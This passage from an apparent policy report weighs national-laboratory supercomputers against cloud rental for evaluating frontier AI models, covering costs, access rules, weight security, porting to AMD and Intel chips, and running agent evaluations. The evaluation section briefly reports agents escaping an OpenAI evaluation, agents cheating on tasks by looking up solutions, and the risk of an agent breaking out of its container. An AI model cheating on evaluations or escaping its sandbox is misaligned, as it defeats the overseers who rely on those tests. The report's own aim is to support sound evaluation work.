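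The team also ran into problems in the 2023 tests that don't appear in a price list. Amazon limited it to 32 nodes with A100 chips, and Google had none available and offered an older model. When a cloud had only some of the nodes a job needed, it charged for those while they sat idle waiting for the rest, which cost the team nearly $50,000. One user could also have spent a whole project's budget, because the controls applied to the cluster and not to individuals. Clouds have far more GPUs now, so the size limits have probably eased, but anyone who rents by the hour still risks paying for idle nodes.

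### Owning, sharing or renting

A team with steady work might consider buying its own machine. The minimum purchase on Lux would keep 320 GPUs in use. Buying that many MI355X chips at $35,000 each would cost $11.2 million. Electricity would cost about $470,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and four engineers might cost $1 million.

Owning the machine costs $18.5 million over five years, or $1.32 per GPU-hour if it never stops. Renting the same number of GPU-hours at $2.10 each would cost $29.4 million, so owning is cheaper only if the team uses the machine at least 63 percent of the time. If the chips are worth replacing after three years, the threshold rises to 88 percent. These figures exclude the cost of the building, so the real thresholds are higher.

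A group that tests models in bursts would fall far short of this. Running the machine hard for eight weeks a year would use about 15 percent of the available time. Sharing solves the problem because other people's jobs fill the gaps, which is a large part of the economic case for a national facility. OLCF expects to deliver about 80 percent of Lux's theoretical hours to users, and few single teams could match that.

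Building shared machines on DOE's scale is expensive, though not by the standards of AI companies. When DOE announced its contracts for the exascale machines in 2019, it valued Frontier at more than $600 million, El Capitan at $600 million and Aurora at more than $500 million. The hardware alone for the first Colossus cost four times as much as the three contracts combined. At the same $35,000 per chip, the GPUs now in Colossus 2 would have cost about $20 billion, which is likely an underestimate because newer chips are more expensive.

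Hardware makes up most of the cost of a laboratory supercomputer. At $2.35 per node-hour, running all the nodes Frontier had in 2023 for a year would cost about $194 million. The contract, spread over five years, accounts for $120 million of this. Electricity would cost about $17 million at the 24.6 megawatts listed in TOP500's *Frontier*. If the rate covers all costs, the remaining $57 million or so pays for staff, maintenance, storage and the building. Keeping the machine for two more years would therefore reduce the price of laboratory time much more than cheaper power would.

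The longer an owner keeps a machine, the further its chips fall behind newer ones. Lux's MI355X chips are only four years newer than Frontier's and much faster. By August 2026, before Lux had opened, Microsoft's Azure had already skipped the MI355X in favour of AMD's next generation, according to Spheron. Customers who rent by the month can switch to newer chips, but those who took Vultr's 48-month price have the same problem as an owner.

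Public machines also take years to start operating. Frontier entered the TOP500 three years after DOE announced the contract. Discovery will take at least as long, since Tom's Hardware reports that it is not due to start until 2029. Aurora is the worst case. According to The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, it was due in 2018 with a speed of 180 petaflop/s, then in 2021 with one exaflop/s, and arrived in 2023 with a peak of nearly two. Researchers waited five extra years, though DOE paid substantially less than planned and Intel wrote off $300 million.

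Delays do less damage to simulation than to AI work, because a simulation method that worked on last year's machine is still worth running, while a frontier AI model may be obsolete within a year. Someone choosing hardware for AI in 2029 is better off with an option to rent than with a machine designed today, unless they need something no cloud offers.

### When a model arrives with three weeks to test it

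Suppose a company releases an open-weight model, and a government agency wants to know within three weeks whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. The agency's team can't use INCITE or ALCC unless it already has an award. The APEX deadline has passed, and Lux's six-month minimum is too long for a three-week job.

That leaves discretionary time. At Oak Ridge, a council and independent referees must approve the project. The lead researcher then goes through a personnel check, which can take 15 days or more, and their institution must sign a user agreement. Only then can the other members apply for accounts, and foreign nationals wait another 15 to 35 days for approval. Even if the referees approved the project on the first day, a new team with one foreign member would need at least a month.

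A cloud company could have the same team working that afternoon. At the retail rate, 20,000 GPU-hours would cost $42,000, assuming that an MI355X does no more work per hour than an H100. With 64 GPUs, the evaluation would take 13 days, leaving a week to correct mistakes.

The best reply from defenders of laboratory machines is that an evaluator should prepare before a new model appears. A team can set up a discretionary project, get its accounts and test its software on an older model, so that it only has to submit the jobs when the new model arrives. The team would need to renew the project every year, and its jobs would wait behind those of INCITE and ALCC projects, but the arrangement is cheap and requires no change in policy.

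OLCF could also give evaluators better terms, such as a standing reservation on Lux. Ten nodes would be 2 percent of the machine and could hold ten copies of a trillion-parameter model. But evaluators would leave those nodes idle between releases, and OLCF's reservation rules are meant to prevent that kind of waste. OLCF could avoid most of it by letting other users run short jobs on the nodes and interrupting those jobs for urgent evaluations.

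DOE has moved faster in an emergency. In 2020, ALCC supplied time for research on COVID-19. Parete-Koon (2021) reports that 21 projects received 2.3 million node-hours on Summit, Frontier's predecessor, equal to more than a third of all the time ALCC projects used on the machine that year. The American Science Cloud describes a future national computing reserve with extra capacity for crises. But a reserve that opens when the government declares a crisis would come too late for most AI evaluations, because a new model, unlike a pandemic, usually isn't an obvious emergency until somebody has tested it.

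Time is free only for work that the team intends to publish, but a developer that lends evaluators an unreleased model may insist on secrecy. Under INCITE's rules, using proprietary software or input data does not by itself make a project proprietary, so a team could probably keep the model secret and still qualify for free time if it published its findings.

### Does public ownership make an evaluator independent?

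Some people would accept the paperwork and the queue because a public machine does not belong to the companies whose models they want to test. Google and Microsoft develop models and also rent out GPUs. Amazon and Oracle run large sites for Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator who rents from any of these companies depends on a business that may lose money if the results are bad. When chips are scarce, that business could delay the evaluator's work without cutting off access, by serving its bigger customers first.

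A user facility has no commercial reason to turn away an unflattering study, because hosting one does not lose it a customer. Evaluators can also use the facility to host model weights that a developer is willing to share with the government but not to put on a competitor's cloud.

Public ownership of the computer often adds little to an evaluator's independence. With a closed model, the evaluator usually relies on the developer for every answer, whoever owns the computer that sends the questions. If the weights are public, the evaluator can rent from a specialist such as Vultr, which does not develop frontier models. Public ownership adds the most independence when a developer hands over the weights of a closed model under conditions.

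DOE is not always a neutral party either. Its programme managers help to decide which ALCC projects get time, and it wants to train its own frontier models, whose weaknesses it might not want to publicise. At Argonne it plans to rely on Oracle, which earns money from OpenAI, and on Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry. An evaluator who moves from a commercial cloud to a national laboratory depends on a government department instead of a company. The safest course is to keep the test software working on both, so that neither can stop the work by refusing access. This takes engineering time, particularly if the rented chips are Nvidia's and the laboratory's are AMD's or Intel's.

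## Bringing a model's weights and software onto a laboratory machine

A team that has won time on a machine still has to get its model running there. It can download an open-weight model, but a closed one requires an agreement with its developer, whose terms may rule out most machines. Either way, the software is likely to need adapting, because most developers write for Nvidia's or Google's chips, and Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and Lux have neither.

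### Copying in an open-weight model

Downloading the 600 GB of Kimi K2.7 Code takes ten minutes at 1 GB per second. The team should put every file on the parallel file system before its job starts, because inference software that tries to download a missing file can fail while the job is using up node-hours.

Some downloads can run code on the machine. Older weight files often use Python's pickle format, which can hide commands that run when someone opens the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels. Some models, including earlier ones in the Kimi K2 family, also come with their own Python files, which a careful team reads before running.

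A team should ask the facility for permission before building a project around a Chinese model. Several US agencies have barred their staff from using DeepSeek's app, mainly because it sends data to China. That objection doesn't apply to a downloaded model running on Frontier, which sends nothing to its developer, but the facility may still have questions about using one.

### Routes to a closed model

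| | Developer's interface | Government cloud | Weights on a laboratory machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the hardware | the developer or its cloud supplier | a cloud company, on an isolated network | the laboratory |
| Can the questions be classified? | no | yes | yes, on a classified machine |
| Porting needed | none | little | depends on the chips |
| Example | Claude at Livermore | NNSA's tests of Claude | o3 on Venado |

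The easiest way to use a model is through the developer's interface, because the laboratory needs no GPUs of its own. Washington Technology's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025) reports that Livermore opened Claude to the whole laboratory this way. More researchers will probably get such access through the Genesis Mission. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies contributing to the mission's consortium.

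With this route, the test questions leave the laboratory. That is fine for most research, but a good test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may need classified questions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) therefore tested successive Claude models in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. The tests led NNSA and Anthropic to develop a filter to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

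The US military also puts closed models on classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense signed agreements with seven companies in May 2026, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. The department left out Anthropic because of a dispute over limits on military use. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was removing Claude from its classified networks within six months.

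OpenAI's military agreement also has limits. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) describes a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans take responsibility for the use of force. A dispute over such terms could cut off an evaluator's access to a model halfway through an unrelated study. DOE does not seem to have followed the Pentagon in excluding Anthropic, since the company was among the contributors to Genesis in October.

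A laboratory that installs a model's weights on its own machine can keep the version used in a study unchanged for as long as its agreement with the developer lasts, and no question has to leave the building. Researchers could also examine the calculations inside the model if the developer allowed it. But few developers will hand over their weights, which are their most valuable files.

### OpenAI's o3 on Venado

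The main precedent is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory had already worked with OpenAI on a study of whether AI models could help someone create a biological threat (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024).

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced a larger agreement, under which OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1, or another reasoning model from the same series, on the Venado supercomputer. Researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

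The weights of OpenAI's o3 arrived in May, the month after the model's release. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI's representatives brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security.

Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 superchips, each combining a CPU with a GPU, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). It also has 920 superchips without GPUs. Vox gives its speed as about 10 exaflop/s, which matches Nvidia's FP8 rating with sparsity. Its BF16 speed is about 2.5 exaflop/s, or 2,560 H100-equivalents, a sixth of Frontier's total. The type of chip probably mattered more to OpenAI than the number, because its models already ran on Nvidia GPUs.

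Scientists first used o3 on Venado for many kinds of research. The laboratory then moved the machine to a classified network, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had said it would when it announced the agreement. Vox dates the move to August, but the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described it as already under way in mid-May, so the move may have taken most of the summer.

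Users reach the model from their desktop computers, much as they would use ChatGPT. They study subjects such as the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats. NVIDIA reports that Venado also runs URSA, the laboratory's research agent, which can propose hypotheses, start simulations and analyse the results. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the new tool. In late 2026, a year into the partnership, Los Alamos reported that use of the models on Venado had increased.

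The move cut off several unclassified projects. Los Alamos plans to replace the lost capacity with Vision, a machine for open science, and to build Mission for classified work. In August 2025 the laboratory expected to install an AI machine for basic research in 2026, and in April 2026 Vox still reported that both machines would debut that summer. By July 2026, NNSA (2026) expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Researchers who lost Venado will therefore have waited well over a year for Vision.

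This is only partly encouraging for outside evaluators. OpenAI let a copy of its weights leave its own premises, but the machine had Nvidia chips and was about to leave the open network. Most outside evaluators could not log in to such a machine. The announcements also describe scientists using o3 as a tool, which is a much smaller concession than letting them examine or alter it. An installed model also becomes outdated quickly, and each newer one requires another delivery, whereas users of the developer's interface can switch on the day of release.

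### Security levels and shared machines

Federal rules grade unclassified computer systems as low, moderate or high by how much harm a breach could do. Moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. OLCF runs both Frontier and Lux under DOE's Moderate controls, which allow export-controlled software and data. It plans to add a Moderate-Enhanced level to Lux for protected health information and data covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting military technology.

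OLCF built a separate environment called Citadel on Summit, a shared machine, so that researchers could work with protected health records. But neither Moderate nor Moderate-Enhanced was designed for model weights, so a developer would have to judge whether either protects them well enough.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND, which studied how to protect weights from a range of attackers, argued that companies would need to start investing in security immediately if AI systems improved quickly.

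Protecting a model's weights is harder on an open-science machine, because people from many countries and employers use it. Frontier gives each job whole nodes, so different users don't share a GPU, and file permissions can stop other users from reading the weights. An administrator can still read them, and so can anyone who steals an administrator's credentials. Nvidia's recent GPUs can encrypt data so that even the machine's operator can't read it, but Frontier's GPUs lack this feature.

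CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* argues more broadly against combining commercial AI work with classified work at the labs. AI training systems and the areas where staff prepare data are often less restricted than the classified networks nearby, and unreleased weights give foreign governments a reason to attack these systems and areas. Officials might mistake an attempt to steal commercial secrets for spying on nuclear weapons, and retaliate accordingly.

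The argument is weaker as a reason to keep weights with their developers, because companies get hacked too. CSIS itself mentions breaches at OpenAI. A well-run laboratory could be safer than a start-up's cluster, but the developer keeps its own copy, so a copy at the laboratory always adds a second target.

El Capitan, which is classified, would protect weights much better. CSIS notes that even closed networks can be attacked, but an intruder can't simply log in from abroad. The same barriers keep out most evaluators. Those who get in need a security review before publishing, and a drive that has been connected to a classified machine generally has to stay in the classified system.

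The best machine therefore depends on who already has the weights. An open-weight model needs no protection from theft, so any unclassified machine will do. If a closed model is already available commercially, most evaluators should use the developer's interface rather than bring the weights onto a laboratory machine. The choice is difficult for an unreleased model that outside experts want to study closely. Lux's planned enhanced level could help, particularly if OLCF gave the project its own nodes and storage, but no developer has publicly agreed to such an arrangement.

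### Software written for other chips

Nvidia has built up its programming platform, CUDA, since 2007. It includes a compiler, mathematical libraries and a lot of carefully tuned code. AMD's equivalent is ROCm, which Frontier, El Capitan and Lux use. ROCm's programming language, HIP, is so similar to CUDA that automatic tools can translate most CUDA programs. Aurora uses Intel's oneAPI, whose language, SYCL, is less similar to CUDA.

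Many researchers never write in any of these languages because they use PyTorch, a Python library that calls the right routines for the chip. PyTorch's AMD version keeps the name "cuda" for the GPU, so a program written for Nvidia often runs on Frontier without changes. On Aurora the GPU is called "xpu", and the team has to change the name wherever it appears. Google's developers mostly use another library, JAX, which also runs on AMD chips. They still have to rewrite any code they tuned by hand for Google's chips.

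Commercial demand should improve the AMD software. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI has contracted for 457 megawatts of computing with AMD's MI455X. Discovery's MI430X belongs to the same generation, so Oak Ridge may eventually benefit from code that companies write for their own clusters. Frontier will benefit much less because its chips are three generations older.

A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU. For long agent tasks, the attention kernels matter most. Fast versions, such as FlashAttention, process the context in blocks small enough to fit in the memory inside each of the GPU's processing units, so they don't have to write the full table of comparisons between tokens to the GPU's main memory.

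The size of this inner memory differs between chips. An H100 has up to 228 KB per unit, Lux's MI355X has 160, and the chips in Frontier and El Capitan have 64. Kimi K2.7 Code stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, so at 16 bits a block of 64 tokens takes up

$$64 \times 576 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 73{,}728 \text{ bytes} = 72 \text{ KB}$$

A kernel that keeps a block this large in inner memory works on an H100 or on Lux, but not on Frontier or El Capitan. Running it on those two machines requires rewriting it with smaller blocks and tuning it again.

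Chips also differ in how many threads they run as a group, with 32 on Nvidia's chips and 64 on AMD's data-centre chips. If a kernel written for groups of 32 adds up one number from each thread, a careless translation to AMD may add up only half the numbers and give no error message.

El Capitan supports the low-precision format FP8, but its MI300A chips read each pattern of bits as half the value it has on Nvidia's chips. For example, 00111000 means 1.0 on an H100 and 0.5 on an MI300A. The pattern that Nvidia uses for negative zero means "not a number" on the MI300A, and a single one can spread through a calculation and ruin the output. The software therefore has to replace that pattern and double the scaling factors when it loads the weights. Lux's newer chips use the same format as Nvidia's.

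Frontier's matrix units treat the smallest 16-bit numbers as zero. In BF16, this affects only numbers below about 10^-38, which hardly ever matter. In FP16, an older 16-bit format with a narrower range, it affects everything below about 0.00006, and training gradients are often smaller than that. BF16 is therefore the better choice for a team that can use either format.

The published 4-bit form of Kimi K2.7 Code is harder to run on Frontier's AMD GPUs because the fastest open kernels for unpacking such weights are designed for Nvidia GPUs. AMD GPUs can use versions written in Triton, a language that compiles for several makers' GPUs, but these are often slower. A team should test the 4-bit form on Frontier before relying on it to fit the model into two nodes.

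An inference engine loads the model, groups users' requests and manages the cache. One of the most widely used is vLLM, which is free and open-source. Its AMD version supports the chips in Frontier, El Capitan and Lux. It also has a version for Intel GPUs, and Argonne gives instructions for using it on Aurora.

Official support for a chip doesn't guarantee support for every model on it. A new model often uses an unusual form of attention or a new way of storing weights, and its developer usually releases code for Nvidia chips first. AMD then writes fast kernels mainly for the MI300 family and newer chips. Intel has wound down the product line used in Aurora, so hardly anyone besides Argonne and Intel has a reason to tune new models for those chips.

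| Machine | Software | Outlook for a new trillion-parameter open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Lux | ROCm | good: current chips, and the model fits on one node |
| El Capitan and Tuolumne | ROCm | fair: well-supported chips, but FP8 weights need conversion |
| Frontier | ROCm | fair to poor: usually runs, often with slower kernels and over several nodes |
| Aurora | oneAPI | poor at first: depends on whether the Intel version covers the model's design |

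GPUs that share a model exchange results through a communication library, which is NCCL on Nvidia's chips, RCCL on AMD's and oneCCL on Intel's. RCCL uses the same commands as NCCL, so programs need few changes to move from Nvidia to AMD. On Frontier, RCCL needs a plug-in to use the Slingshot interconnect properly. Without it, RCCL falls back on ordinary network connections. The results are still correct but arrive much more slowly, and a team that doesn't know about the plug-in may blame the GPUs.

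Mixture-of-experts models are more demanding because they send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. DeepSeek published a fast library for this traffic, DeepEP, but built it on Nvidia's communication software. A team using a machine without Nvidia GPUs needs a substitute or has to use a slower general-purpose method.

AI models can now do part of this work. In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, OpenAI describes a chip it designed so that AI could program it. If kernels become easy to write, a small team could port a model that would once have needed specialists from AMD, though the team would still have to check that the new kernels are correct.

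### Checking that a port is faithful

A faulty port can change a model's scores even if the model still produces fluent text. Arithmetic errors tend to make a model less capable, which is dangerous in a safety evaluation because a team testing whether the model can plan a cyberattack may wrongly conclude that it can't.

Even developers miss such faults. In August and September 2025, some people who wrote to Claude in English got answers with stray Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic, which runs the model on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, traced the stray characters to a configuration error on its servers with Google chips. It also found that a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. Anthropic's routine evaluations did not detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

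The software that runs the model can also cause failures. In 2025 Moonshot released a tool that sends the same requests to different companies hosting Kimi K2 and counts how often the model calls another program in the wrong format. Some hosts had many more failures than Moonshot's own service. On vLLM, the causes included errors in how the engine formatted the conversation before passing it to the model. An evaluator could easily have mistaken these failures for a weakness of the model.

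The basic check is to rerun a known benchmark and compare scores. A run of the same questions with the same settings on Nvidia hardware is a better reference than a published score, which is convenient but may reflect different instructions or a longer answer limit. Sixteen rented H100s can hold Kimi K2.7 Code with memory to spare, and a few hours on them should cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

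The team then has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Suppose the benchmark has $n$ questions, and the two machines disagree on a fraction $d$ of them, meaning that one gets the question right and the other gets it wrong. If the port is faithful, each machine should win about half of these disagreements. The standard error of the difference in scores is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Suppose a model answers the same 500 questions on both machines, and on 10 percent of them it is right on one machine and wrong on the other. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then 1.4 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap of more than 2.8 points only about one time in twenty. If the model scores 80 percent on Nvidia chips and 76 percent on Frontier, the port is probably faulty. A score of 79 percent on Frontier would be very little evidence either way,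 and the team would need several thousand more answers to detect a real loss of one point.

Comparing probabilities is faster and more sensitive. The team gives both machines the same text and records the probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. A hundred passages of 2,000 tokens yield 200,000 comparisons. By the 2*ND* rule, that takes 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or about half a minute on one H100.

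The probabilities from the two machines will never match exactly, because their chips add numbers in different orders and round differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can make the router pick another expert. The team can find out how much variation is harmless by running the text twice on the Nvidia machine, grouping the passages differently each time. If Frontier's results differ from either run by much more than the two runs differ from each other, something is wrong.

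The pattern of the differences often indicates the cause. If they appear only after the first few thousand tokens, the attention kernel is a likely source. If they begin in one layer and grow from there, the team can compare that layer's output on both machines and check how the software loaded the layer's weights.

This test covers only how the model reads text, so it would miss a fault in how the engine chooses tokens or formats tool calls. The team therefore still needs the benchmark, preferably one with long contexts and tool use like those in the real evaluation. The team should also repeat both checks after every update to ROCm or vLLM, since an update can replace a kernel without the team noticing.

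## Running evaluations of frontier-scale models

Testing a model as an agent requires GPUs to run the model, an isolated computer where it can act, and a record of everything it does. For example, if one of the 10,000 example tasks is to break into a small web server, Kimi K2.7 Code generates commands on the GPUs and runs them on the isolated computer. Laboratory supercomputers have plenty of GPUs, but the other two requirements are harder for them to meet.

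### The steps of a run

The evaluators first start an inference engine that accepts requests at a network address. Each agent sends hundreds of requests over several hours, so the engine has to keep running at the same address throughout. It also needs GPUs with fast memory, because the model spends most of its time generating text.

For every task, other software creates a sandbox. The sandbox for the hacking task would contain the agent's tools and the target web server. Sandboxes run on ordinary processors and are mostly idle while the model writes. But a large evaluation needs hundreds of them at once, and each must start as an identical clean copy.

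The agent then works in a loop. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the software adds the output to the context before prompting the model for the next command.

Evaluators need to limit agents' internet access carefully. An agent may have to download a programming library, but with free access it could also look up the solution to the task. Evaluators can prevent some cheating by copying the necessary libraries in advance and blocking everything else. The escape of agents from an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 also shows why isolation matters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. NIST reports that CAISI has published lessons on how models cheat in agent evaluations and uses AI tools to search transcripts for problems.

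Some tasks are easy to grade. A hacking task might hide a secret string on the server, and the agent passes if it reports the string. For other tasks, a second model has to read the transcript and judge the work. People should still read a sample of the transcripts, because an agent can pass by cheating or fail because its sandbox broke.

This requires complete logs. The text of 10 billion tokens takes up only about 40 GB, but many programs save the whole context again with every request. With 300 requests per task and 64,000 tokens per request, the logs would grow to nearly 800 GB. OLCF deletes files older than 90 days from Frontier's main file system, so a team there has to archive its logs if it wants to check a surprising result later.

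Finally, the evaluators repeat the tasks, each time with fresh sandboxes and exactly the same settings.

### Where a batch queue gets in the way

An agent that writes 300,000 tokens at 13 tokens per second needs over six hours for the writing alone, so Frontier's two-hour limit on small jobs would interrupt every such task several times. The sandbox is harder to save than the agent's conversation, because a half-finished program or an open connection to the target server may not survive a restart. The agent could then fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The separate queue that lets small jobs run for 24 hours is a much better choice.

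Aurora's production queue is even less suitable. ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora* lists a minimum of 256 nodes per job, although one copy of the example model needs only two. Jobs of up to 1,024 nodes must also finish within 12 hours. Aurora's "capacity" queue suits an agent evaluation well, because a job there can use 1 to 16 nodes for up to seven days and each user can run two jobs at once.

The capacity queue has drawbacks too. ALCF calls node failures on Aurora "a fact of life", so a week-long run needs software that restarts a failed server and repeats the affected tasks. According to ALCF, Argonne's scheduler also gives larger jobs higher priority, so a small job may wait a long time. A team that needs a particular week can request a reservation at least five business days ahead.

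The network causes other problems. In ALCF's *Inference with vLLM on Aurora*, users send outgoing traffic through a proxy, a server that relays it to the internet. Some programs ignore proxy settings and fail to connect. The team also needs its own way to give each sandbox a separate list of permitted sites, since everyone on the machine shares the proxy.

Sandboxes are awkward to run on the GPU nodes. The usual setup of Docker, a popular sandboxing tool, requires administrator rights, which users of shared supercomputers generally don't have. Sandboxes also need processor cores. A Frontier node has 56 cores available to users by default, so 800 sandboxes with one core each would fill 15 nodes. Reserving those nodes for sandboxes would leave 120 GPUs idle. A facility's security staff may object to agents practising cyberattacks inside its network.

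The team could run the sandboxes on ordinary rented servers and use the laboratory's GPUs only for the model. However, a model server started in a batch job normally has an address only inside the laboratory's network, and the address disappears when the job ends. To connect from the rented servers, the team needs a permanent gateway, which only the facility can provide.

### Services that stay up

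Lux handles this better because part of it runs Kubernetes. A user describes what should be running, such as one inference server with eight GPUs, and Kubernetes starts the server, replaces it after a crash and keeps a fixed address pointing to it. OLCF's Lux guide covers long-running deployments, permanent storage and web addresses for users' applications. A team could use Kubernetes to run both the model and its sandboxes.

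OLCF says that the shares of Lux under Kubernetes and Slurm will change with demand, so it is hard to know how many nodes a persistent service could get. Isolation is also a concern, because Kubernetes normally runs programs in containers that share the node's operating system kernel, and an agent that finds a flaw in the kernel could escape its container. Virtual machines are safer for hacking tests, but the team would have to ask OLCF whether it can use them.

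Argonne has gone further and runs models for its users. Collins (2026) announced the service in May in *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*. The service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces, so most agent software needs only a new address and a login. *FIRST* (2025) describes the underlying software, which keeps some models loaded on "hot" nodes and adds nodes when demand rises. The software also has a batch mode, which would suit grading because nobody is waiting for the answers.

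Salim (2026), in *ALCF Inference Service*, lists the hardware:

| Machine | Nodes for inference | Chips per node | Chip memory per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 10 | 8 Nvidia A100 | 320 GB |
| Metis | 6 | 16 SambaNova SN40L | – |
| Minerva | 8 | 8 Nvidia B200 | 1,440 GB |
| Tara | 672 | 4 Nvidia GH200 | 384 GB |

Minerva is the most useful of these for frontier-scale models. ALCF's *Minerva* describes it as a machine designed for inference, with 64 B200s. One node can hold Kimi K2.7 Code, which takes up 600 GB, and still have about 840 GB left for the cache. The larger Kimi K3 would need two nodes. In August, Salim described how the service sends requests to Sophia, Metis and Minerva, but did not describe a connection to Tara, which has far more GPUs.

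The service already handles evaluations. ALCF reports that researchers sent more than 50,000 requests to 15 models and finished about 40 percent sooner than if they had deployed the models themselves. The example is a much larger job, with about 3 million requests.

The catalogue limits evaluations of the strongest open-weight models. In August it included Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and a Mistral model with 675 billion weights, but no Chinese models. ALCF would have to add Kimi before evaluators could test it there. ALCF also chooses the number format and software version, and either can affect scores, so evaluators should ask which are in use and request notice before they change.

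Long agent runs are a weak point of the service. Salim warns that it still needs better streaming, which means sending each piece of an answer as the model generates it. Without reliable streaming, a proxy may cut off a slow request as if it had failed, which can look like a model failure.

*New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026) describes the service's users as scientists affiliated with DOE laboratories and the Genesis Mission. Salim says anyone with an Argonne or ALCF account can log in, so an outside evaluator could probably get access by first winning a small discretionary award.

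Oak Ridge's inference service is less useful here because the largest model OLCF lists for it, gpt-oss-120b, has about an eighth as many weights as the example model. Existing OLCF projects can apply for access by email.

### Published speeds on Aurora

A team can also build a temporary service inside a batch job. *ExaServe* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this on up to 256 Aurora nodes with 3,072 copies of a model. Together they answered 27,100 requests per second and processed 3.8 million tokens per second. At that speed, 10 billion tokens would take 44 minutes.

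The figure is a poor guide for frontier-scale models. Globus Labs' *EXASERVE* (2026) identifies the model as Llama-3-8B, small enough for each copy to fit on half a GPU. The requests were also short, about 140 tokens each, whereas an agent may send 64,000 tokens of context. Even under these easy conditions, the model's basic arithmetic used only about 9 percent of the BF16 speed Argonne measured for an Aurora node.

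A test with Llama-3.1-405B is more relevant because each copy needed two nodes, as Kimi K2.7 Code probably would. Globus Labs increased the number of copies from two to 128 and got about two thirds of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. The small model reached 96 percent in a separate test without streaming, so some of the difference may come from streaming rather than the model's size.

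One of two bottlenecks that Wang and colleagues found in the serving software was a central proxy that relayed all the answers. With streaming, it peaked at about 4,700 requests per second, although the model servers could have handled more. This limit hardly matters for agents, since 800 agents each making a request every 80 seconds would send only ten requests per second.

Start-up time is a bigger concern. Some of the coordination work grows with the square of the number of nodes, and starting the service on 256 nodes took about 30 minutes. That delay is manageable for a team with a 12-hour limit, but it would use a quarter of a two-hour limit. Evaluators can largely avoid the problem by running several small services instead of one large one.

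On Aurora, ALCF recommends using eight of the twelve half-GPUs in each node and dividing a model's layers equally between nodes. Kimi K2.7 Code has 61 layers, a prime number, so they cannot be divided equally. The team would have to either use software that accepts unequal shares or split every layer across the two nodes and send much more data between them.

### The example evaluation on four Lux nodes

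The estimate below assumes that each of the 10,000 tasks involves reading 700,000 tokens and writing 300,000, with an average context of 64,000 tokens, and that a node runs 200 tasks at once.

For each new token, the GPUs read nearly all 600 GB of weights. They also read the cache, which takes up 4.5 GB per task at 16 bits, or 900 GB for 200 tasks. The node's eight GPUs have a combined memory speed of 64 TB per second. If they achieve 30 percent of it, as in Epoch AI's comparison with Nvidia benchmarks, each step takes

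$$\frac{600\text{ GB} + 900\text{ GB}}{0.3 \times 64{,}000\text{ GB/s}} \approx 0.078\text{ seconds}$$

Each step writes one token for every task, so the node writes about 2,560 tokens per second, or 13 per task. At that rate, writing all 3 billion tokens takes 325 node-hours. Reading is limited by arithmetic instead of memory speed. It accounts for 70 percent of the evaluation's 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP and takes about 54 node-hours at 40 percent utilisation, which brings the total to about 380 node-hours.

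AMD's software may not match these Nvidia-based percentages. Using the earlier pessimistic assumption of 3 percent utilisation for everything, the evaluation would need about 1,000 node-hours:

| | Hopeful estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lux node-hours | 380 | 1,000 |
| Time on four nodes | 4 days | 10 days |
| GPU cost at the estimated Lux rate ($1.45 per GPU-hour) | $4,400 | $12,000 |
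| Cost of the same GPUs in a cloud ($2.10 per GPU-hour) | $6,400 | $17,000 |

Rented MI355X chips would finish the job in the same time as Lux, provided the cloud company has 32 available. They would probably cost a few thousand dollars more, but Lux's minimum purchase is too large for a job this small. A project with free Genesis time could do at least five runs a year with an average share of 5,900 node-hours.

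Sandboxes can add thousands of dollars to the bill. Running 800 of them with one processor core each, at an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, costs about $3,800 over four days and $10,000 over ten. Several sandboxes can share a core because most are idle at any moment, but the team should first check that sharing doesn't make programs time out.

Grading may also add to the compute required. If a model of the same size reads all 10 billion tokens once, it needs about 80 more node-hours, which would increase the optimistic estimate by a fifth.

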